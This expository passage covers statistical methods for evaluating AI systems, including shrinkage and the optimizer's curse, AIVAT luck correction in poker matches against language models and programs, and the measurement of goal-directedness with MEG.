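Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, use pooling to save money. Their method estimates a coding agent's score on a whole benchmark from a tenth of its tasks. It groups tasks on which every earlier agent had the same result, so that one new result also changes the estimate for the rest of the group. A new agent's results can still differ within a group. On the largest benchmark, for instance, about 41% of the tasks had not been solved by any earlier agent, and new agents solved 1.8% of those.

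Across four versions of SWE-bench, the method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 2.48 for the best rival. Most of the improvement came from using the results so far to choose each new task. Choosing tasks at random instead, with the rest of the method unchanged, raised the error to 3.09. Ignoring uncertainty about group success rates raised it only to 1.81, and the 95% interval for that difference included zero. Accounting for this uncertainty helped most on the largest benchmark, where groups averaged eight tasks and the error fell from 1.33 to 0.72.

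The tests replayed recorded results, with one fixed outcome for each agent and task. HSPR therefore predicts the score from one particular benchmark run, including the effect of luck. Bjarnason and colleagues found that such a score typically varies by about 1.5 points between runs, so an evaluator who wants the agent's expected score has to add that uncertainty to HSPR's own error.

### The optimizer's curse

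Luck is a bigger problem when somebody picks the top scorer. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is too high on average, because a system is more likely to come first if it was lucky. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, like the best of three runs.

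The top score tends to overstate its system's true strength even when every score is published. Suppose an evaluator runs each of 100 systems once, drawn from the group with a mean of 6 bits and a spread of 2. With bell-shaped noise of 1.85 bits, the top score will average 12.8 bits, but the top scorer's true strength will average only 9.7. With ten runs per system, these averages are 11.2 and 10.9. If some systems have fewer runs than others, they are also more likely to rank first, because their scores vary more.

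Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before choosing a system. A shrunk estimate is the average true strength of systems with the same score, so it allows for the luck that high scores tend to include. If the evaluator has described the group correctly, the system with the highest shrunk estimate will, on average, be as strong as estimated, but some of the curse remains if the description is wrong.

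### Funds and trading accounts without skill

Investors looking for the best fund manager face the same problem. In 2010, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tested how much of American mutual funds' success could be luck. They estimated each fund's alpha, the part of its return that the market and a few other common factors don't explain. Then they subtracted that alpha from the fund's monthly returns, creating a copy of the fund with the same ups and downs but no skill.

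Next they built artificial histories by drawing 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, using the same months for every fund to preserve the funds' tendency to rise and fall together. They did this 10,000 times and compared the best and worst simulated funds with the real ones. After costs, few real funds seemed to have enough skill to earn back what they charged. Before costs, the best real funds did better and the worst did worse than luck alone could explain. True alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fitted these extremes reasonably well, and that figure gives an estimate of the skill variance needed for shrinkage.

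Trading contests between AI models are much harder to interpret. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives through a single $10,000 account. Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek V3.1 gained about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%.

The six accounts lost 28% on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. If the models all had the same expected loss and their results differed only by luck, the best account would do at least as well as Qwen3 Max's about 36% of the time, assuming the results are independent and normally distributed. Qwen3 Max's result is therefore unsurprising even if the models were equally skilled. But one account per model isn't enough to tell how much of the spread is luck, so the models may still differ in skill.

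Fama and French could estimate luck because they had a long series of returns for most funds. An evaluator could try the same with an AI model's daily returns, but a 17-day contest provides very few. Skill is also hard to detect over a short period, because expected gains grow in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of luck grows with the square root of time. Traders often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of cash divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. Suppose the models' true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 1, which would be a large spread in skill. The weight on a model's own result would then be 0.04 after 17 days, 0.5 after a year and 0.9 after nine years.

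Opening ten accounts for each model would show how much its choices vary, but all ten would share the same market. A model that tends to bet on rising prices would look skilled in every account if prices happened to rise. Testing each model over separate periods would be better. Past prices can supply many such periods, although a model may have learned from its training data how prices moved in them.

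### When the group is wrong

Shrinking toward a poorly chosen group can make estimates worse. The textbook chapter argues that a fan would never have pooled Clemente with 17 ordinary players, because he had been one of the best hitters in baseball for years. Similarly, an evaluator who shrinks a new AI model's score toward the average of all earlier models will tend to underestimate progress. If the latest generation averages 9 bits instead of 6, with the same spread of 2, a one-run estimate of 12 should shrink to 10.6 bits, not 9.2.

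An evaluator can allow for such trends by shrinking scores toward a prediction based on release date, training compute or the model's predecessor. The evaluator should choose the group or prediction before seeing the scores, because otherwise someone could pick whichever one makes a favoured system look better.

The assumed spread matters as well as the mean. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues assumed that subjects would differ by roughly 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%, but the actual gap was 37 points. Thousands of questions were enough to override the assumption. With a fixed spread of 0.1, however, the estimate for a subject with only ten questions would keep just 2% of its observed difference from the group. Assuming a wider spread seems safer for small datasets, where hierarchical models are supposed to help most.

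Shrinkage can also be unfair, because two agents with identical records can get different estimates if one comes from a developer with a weaker history. This is reasonable for a forecast but would be a strange way to award a prize. The textbook chapter remarks that Clemente could fairly have complained if his shrunk average had determined his next salary.

### When a system really is exceptional

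The textbook chapter also tested how shrinkage treats unusual players by simulating a thousand seasons from all the players' true averages. James–Stein had a lower total error than the simulated averages, but it did worse for the two best hitters and the two worst. For Clemente, its typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.049 for his simulated averages, and all thousand shrunk estimates were too low.

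An error like this could be serious if the strength is dangerous. Suppose any system above 10 bits needs special safeguards, and an evaluator runs a thousand systems from the group in the earlier example once each. With bell-shaped noise, about 23 systems are truly above 10 bits, but 71 have raw scores above it and only 3 have shrunk estimates above it. Shrinkage gives the best guess for each system, but the guesses are less spread out than the true strengths, so too few of them are extreme.

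An evaluator who cares about a threshold should calculate the probability that each system is above it. The system with a one-run score of 12 bits has a shrunk estimate of 9.2, which is below the 10-bit threshold, but it still has a 29% chance of being above it. That chance may well be high enough to justify precautions.

Another remedy is to limit the adjustment. The textbook chapter tried a version of James–Stein that never moves a score by more than one standard deviation of its noise. Clemente's typical error fell from 0.077 to 0.056. In this case, protecting the exceptional players also lowered the total squared error over all 18 players, from about 0.024 to 0.020. With the same limit, the 12-bit system's score would shrink to 10.15 bits instead of 9.2.

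A heavier-tailed prior (a starting assumption that allows for more extreme systems) addresses the cause more directly. Suppose a single run gives an estimate of 16 bits. If the evaluator assumes a bell curve with a mean of 6 bits and a spread of 2, the full best-of-N calculation lowers the estimate to 8.7 bits. If the evaluator instead assumes that one system in twenty comes from a population with a spread of 8 bits, the calculation gives 12.5 bits, because the result is then about equally likely to have come from a lucky ordinary system or an exceptional one.

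The two explanations predict very different second runs. If the second run is as good as the first, the estimate rises to about 16 bits with the heavier-tailed prior. With the bell curve it rises to only about 11, so an evaluator who ruled out exceptional systems at the start would still be badly wrong.

Extra runs are therefore most valuable for systems with surprising scores. An evaluator with 100 systems could run each once and then run the top ten another nine times each. This takes 190 runs, while running every system ten times would take 1,000. Some strong systems will miss the top ten through bad luck, so a safety evaluator may want to retest more than ten. Pilditch's stopping tool uses a related idea within a single evaluation. It pools results across questions and puts the remaining effort into the uncertain ones.

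## Removing luck from a recorded run

Retesting uncertain cases works only when an evaluator can collect more runs. In 2015, four poker specialists played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by a margin that professionals consider huge. Burch, Schmid and colleagues noted in *AIVAT* (2016) that the result was still on the edge of statistical significance. An evaluator who can't collect that many runs can try to learn more from each one, either by subtracting the effect of chance events from the result or by scoring the system's decisions instead of its results.

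### Subtracting a chance event

Suppose a game includes a fair coin toss. A good toss puts the player in a position worth 6 points on average, and a bad one in a position worth −4, so the game is worth 1 point before the toss. In one recorded run, the toss is good and the player finishes with 9 points. The toss contributed 6 − 1 = 5 points of luck, so the evaluator subtracts 5 to get a corrected payoff of 4. After a bad toss, the evaluator would add 5 points instead.

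Good and bad tosses are equally likely, so the corrections average zero and the corrected payoff has the same average as the raw one. It also varies less. If the toss were the only source of luck, the raw payoffs would be 6 and −4, and every corrected payoff would be 1.

The evaluator may have the wrong values for the two positions. Suppose its estimates are 20 and 0, with an average of 10. It then subtracts 10 after a good toss and adds 10 after a bad one, so the adjustment still averages zero. Payoffs of 6 and −4 become −4 and 6, which leaves their spread and average unchanged. If the evaluator instead had the correct values swapped, the payoffs would become 11 and −9, which doubles the spread but leaves the average at 1.

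The probabilities have to be right. If the evaluator assumes a fair coin but the good result comes up 60% of the time, the original correction averages −1 point and makes the player look worse than they are.

Statisticians call the subtracted quantity a control variate. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the standard formula for how much variance it can remove. If its correlation with the payoff is r and the evaluator scales it as well as possible, a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance remains. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, in which case about a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

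### AIVAT step by step

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) applies this idea to games such as poker, where players bet on private cards. Earlier methods corrected only for lucky cards. But good poker players also have to be unpredictable, so they bluff on some weak hands and not on others, and a bluff can happen to come at a good moment. If the evaluator knows how often a player bluffs, AIVAT can treat the decision to bluff as another chance event and correct for that luck too.

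To score a finished hand, the evaluator needs the strategy of at least one player and a value function, which estimates how much each position is worth. The procedure is:

1. Replace the actual payoff with an average over all the private cards the known player might have held, giving more weight to cards with which that player was more likely to act the same way.
2. For each card that chance dealt, add the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come, and subtract the estimated value after the card that did come.
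3. Do the same for each choice the known player made, using that player's own probabilities.

The first step works because the opponent couldn't see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. Burch and colleagues illustrate this with Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Player 1 holds a queen, the opponent holds a king, the shared card is a jack, and player 1 loses 5 chips. Player 1 could also have held the other queen and lost 5, the other king and tied, or the other jack and won 5 with a pair. If player 1 would have played all four cards the same way, the average result is −1.25 chips, which replaces the loss of 5.

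For the third step, suppose a player bluffs a quarter of the time in some position. The estimated value is 3 after a bluff and −1 otherwise, so the average is 0. The evaluator subtracts 3 when the player bluffs and adds 1 when the player doesn't.

Each correction averages zero for the same reason as in the coin toss, so AIVAT is unbiased with any value function chosen in advance. Burch and colleagues point out that players therefore can't improve their expected score by adapting their play to the scoring method.

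In a test on a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 13 big blinds per hand to 4 (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as poker's unit of account). The same precision therefore takes about a tenth as many hands. Correcting only for lucky cards reduced the standard deviation by 18%.

The value function in this test was too crude to distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, Burch and colleagues could compute nearly exact values, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when a strong program played itself. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, those values fitted the play less well, and AIVAT removed 75%.

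### DeepStack and Pluribus

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used AIVAT to evaluate their poker program, DeepStack, against 33 professionals. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, and professionals consider 5 a sizeable margin. The AIVAT estimate was similar, at 48.6, but it was more than 20 standard errors above zero instead of just over 4.

The standard deviation fell by 85%, equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. The reduction was larger than in the earlier simulations because DeepStack's value function was much more accurate. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also links better value estimates to lower variance. The extra precision made individual matches informative. Eleven professionals completed 3,000 hands each, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

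For Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, the correction changed the sign of the result. Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five humans:

| | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| After AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

The raw result is compatible with a clear win or a heavy loss. The corrected result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, and a program that only broke even would do at least that well about 3% of the time. Reaching the same precision without AIVAT would have taken roughly 124,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm conclude that Pluribus was superhuman. The data support a win, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 10 big blinds per 100 hands.

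### Choosing the value function first

AIVAT's guarantee requires the evaluator to choose the value function before seeing the data. In the coin-toss game, an evaluator who already knows that the good result came up could claim that the good position is worth −100 and the bad one 100. The correction would then add 100 points to the player's score. It would still average zero over all possible tosses, but the evaluator chose the values to raise the score for the toss that occurred.

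Kim and Sandholm did this on purpose with the Pluribus hands. They first adjusted the value function to make each player's corrected results as steady as possible. All 14 players then seemed to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Next they adjusted it to support whatever conclusion they wanted, and got p-values below 10⁻⁶⁰ both for the claim that every player had won and for the claim that every player had lost. They know of no real evaluation that made this mistake.

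An evaluator can still learn a value function from recorded hands if each hand is corrected using values learned from other hands. Kim and Sandholm tried this too, without access to Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards. With 1,000 training hands at a time, the standard error was 9.9, worse than the 8.8 from counting chips. Giving less weight to hands whose values were uncertain reduced it to 7.5, with an estimated bias of 0.3. They report that the weighted version needs 43% fewer hands than their unweighted one, but it needs about 27% fewer than counting chips.

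### Duplicate deals

Evaluators can also cancel some luck without a value function by dealing the same cards twice and swapping the players' seats. The Claudico match used this method, as *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) explains. Each specialist had a partner who played the same deals with the hands swapped, because a player who had already seen a deal could not play it again fairly.

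Suppose one specialist holds two aces against Claudico's two kings and wins $5,000. The specialist's partner holds the kings against Claudico's aces and loses $10,000. The humans lose $5,000 overall, so Claudico did better with the same cards. The Annual Computer Poker Competition scored its matches similarly. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) defines a player's duplicate score as the number of chips they win beyond what the opponent won in the same seat, averaged over both seats.

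The earlier formula for correlated runs gives the average of two games a variance of V · (1 + r)/2, where V is the variance of one game and r is the correlation between the two. In a mirrored pair, good cards in one game mean bad cards in the other, so r is negative and the pair is more informative than two independent games. *Seeding for Success* (2025) found that mirroring reduced the variance per game in poker from 0.249 to 0.113 when each game was scored as a win or a loss. This implies a correlation of about −0.55, and means that mirrored pairs need less than half as many games for the same precision.

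Some luck always remains, because the two games stop matching once the players make different decisions. If one player folds where the other stays in, the later cards matter in only one of the games.

Language models are well suited to duplicate deals because they can play the second game with no memory of the first. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played each other at two-player poker. Each pair played 10,000 deals from both sides, for a total of 900,000 hands. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. GPT-5.2's 95% interval didn't overlap with any other model's.

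Even a precise average depends on the opponents. Grok 4 came third, with 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Large wins against weak models such as GPT-5 mini raised its average.

### Language models against a known opponent

AIVAT needs the strategy of only one player, so the developers of a poker program can use it to test anybody who plays against that program. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program. The benchmark reports each part of the correction. For three of the models, in big blinds per 100 hands, it works out as follows:

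| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won | +29.1 | +20.9 | −26.3 |
| Averaged over the program's possible cards | +5.5 | +5.6 | −26.0 |
| After also removing the luck of the deal | −4.1 | −1.6 | −14.6 |
| After also removing luck in the program's choices | −17.8 | −20.4 | −16.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead of a superhuman opponent, but they were lucky, and both have losing scores after the correction. GPT-5.3 lost chips but has the best corrected score of the three. The standard errors are 3 to 4.4, so the corrected scores are too close to rank these models.

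Corrections this large are unsurprising. With the spread that Burch and colleagues measured, the raw result of 5,000 hands has a standard error of about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, and the players here could bet twice as much on each hand.

A later test shows that about 5,000 hands can still be too few. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models a library of rules written by expert players. Against the same program, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 ± 2.5 to 5.7 ± 2.1, a clear improvement. Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell from 17.0 ± 2.8 to 8.7 ± 6.4. If the ± figures are standard errors, Claude's improvement is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be luck.

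The luck in the language model's own choices also remains in all these scores, because nobody knows the exact probabilities of its actions. An evaluator who can save and restore the agent's state could correct for this luck without knowing those probabilities. The evaluator has the agent make the same decision a few more times from the saved state, adds the average estimated value after those fresh decisions to the score, and subtracts the estimated value after the original one. The correction averages zero because the fresh decisions have the same probabilities as the original. This should work for coding agents as well as poker players, given a reasonable way to estimate how promising a half-finished attempt is.

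Removing luck gives a system's expected payoff against the opponents it met, which can hide serious weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random, but could lose every time to anyone who noticed the habit. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark misses such weaknesses because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. Moravčík and colleagues report that a specially designed opponent could beat four leading poker programs by more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

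### Scoring decisions

An evaluator can avoid some of the luck in an outcome by scoring the decisions that led to it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this for chess, using the engine Stockfish to estimate each model's chance of winning throughout a game. The models were about level in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle game. Because a game has dozens of moves but only one result, this analysis gets much more information from each run. It requires an engine that plays better than the models being scored.

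*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that requires only a goal and a record of choices. It measures how much better the goal predicts those choices than random guessing does.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The evaluator considers a range of model mice that get the cheese more or less often and are otherwise as random as possible. Each one chooses an option with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and a higher β makes the mouse head for the cheese more reliably. The evaluator picks the model that best predicts the real mouse and calculates

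MEG = average of ln(model's probability for the actual choice) − ln(1/number of options).

If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts that choice with probability 0.8. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every choice with certainty, so its average log probability is 0 and the MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

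MEG doesn't change if the evaluator rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them. It is zero for a random system, and it falls when the goal gets easier. In one experiment, agents had to reach a goal area next to a cliff while wind pushed them. Enlarging the goal area lowered the best policy's MEG, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its choices are just as predictable from the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative when a system does worse than chance, which seems necessary for measuring how strongly a system steers toward the goal.

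### The bias in small samples

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, an evaluator who has only recorded runs can average over them, instead of using the system's true probabilities, to get an "unbiased and consistent" estimate. The estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of runs grows, but it is unbiased only if the evaluator chose the model mouse without using those runs. The definition calls for the model that predicts best, and a model chosen on the same runs also fits the chance outcomes in them.

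A mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of zero. If it happens to go to the cheese in a single recorded run, the best model is one that always goes to the cheese. If it goes the other way, the best model is one that always avoids the cheese. Either model predicts the one recorded choice with certainty, so the estimate from a single run is always 0.69.

More runs reduce the excess. If the mouse's true rate is p and its observed rate is q, fitting the model to the data raises the score by about (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The average of (q − p)² over n runs is p(1 − p)/n, so the average excess is about 1/(2n). The exact averages are:

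| Runs | Estimate for a random mouse (true value 0) | Estimate for an 80% mouse (true value 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.20 |

Giving worse-than-chance behaviour a negative sign makes the random mouse's estimates average zero, but after one run the 80% mouse's estimates would still average 0.42, more than twice its true value.

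The bias does not affect the experiments in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, because the researchers knew the policies' probabilities. It matters for anyone who applies MEG to logs of a real agent. It is worse if the evaluator also has to learn the goal from the logs, because each extra fitted parameter adds roughly another 1/(2n) when there are many runs, and with a flexible model the evaluator can fit a goal to almost any short record.

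Subtracting 1/(2n) removes most of the excess once there are around ten runs. A safer method is to fit the model on some runs and score it on others, which never overstates MEG on average. But if the fitted model gives a choice zero probability and the mouse makes that choice in a later run, the score is minus infinity. Laplace's rule avoids this by giving a probability of 2/3, instead of 1, to a choice the mouse made in its only run.

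Long runs also help. If each run contained 100 separate cheese choices, the 80% mouse would have a MEG of 19 nats per run, but the excess after a single run would still be only about half a nat. One long record can therefore be enough to measure how consistently a system pursues a goal, if the system faces many similar decisions and makes them independently.

### Trying hard and succeeding

A system can pursue a goal consistently and still fail. Suppose wind carries a mouse to the wrong end of the corridor in a quarter of its runs, whichever way it sets off. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69 nats but gets the cheese only 75% of the time. In a corridor without wind, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19 nats but gets the cheese 80% of the time.

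Failure can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate ability from effort by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured capabilities predict:

goal-directedness = (achieved − random)/(predicted − random).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can by stacking two blocks chosen from a set of three to five. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

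Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A weaker optimizer with a predicted height of 15.8 cm would score 1 if its towers averaged exactly that, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most fell short of 1, and every model measured the blocks less often when the measurements were part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

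The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait of each model. The score still depends on the assumption that models try harder on the small tests than on the large task. A model that is equally careless on both would have a low predicted height and could score 1. The researchers also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. This was rare for the larger models, but it could inflate the score of a model that tends to get stuck or give up.

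*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the same problem of telling inability from indifference. The agent's performance held up when researchers changed its surroundings without changing the task's difficulty, but goal-like cues unrelated to the task distracted it. Unlike a success rate, tests like these give an evaluator some idea of why a system failed.

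### The objection that goals depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions such scores using several variations of the mouse's corridor. If the corridor has no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is again equally good.

MEG is zero in both cases, because no choice affects the mouse's utility and the only available model is the random one. The critique's objection is that zero is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But a zero there means only that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese, which seems right.

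A harder objection is that runs cannot fully settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. If two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every run, no number of runs can tell them apart. An evaluator can design runs that separate some goals, for instance by putting cheese and a yellow sponge in different places, but some finer distinction will always remain untested.

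This is a serious problem for discovering what a system wants. It matters less for measuring optimization strength, because the evaluator specifies the goal in advance. A mouse that wants something yellow still steers toward cheese in a corridor where only the cheese is yellow. The result may not carry over to a corridor with a yellow sponge, so the evaluator has to say which settings the score covers.

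The critique's last behavioural example has two mice that must each predict what the other will do. Calculating their best strategies quickly becomes impractical. Poker has the same structure, so evaluators instead measure a player's results against a particular opponent. AIVAT does this without knowing the tested player's strategy.

The critique argues that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either. It describes an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Attempts to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This is narrow evidence, because the experiment covered the raw weights of small classifiers, not the internal activity of an agent at work.

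They still accept that these scores can be useful if evaluators are open about their assumptions, which can change the scores a lot. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose points to the correct end only 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 if the evaluator models it as knowing where the cheese is, and 0.69 if the evaluator models it as knowing only what it smells. The recorded runs are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports either figure also has to report what the mouse could observe.
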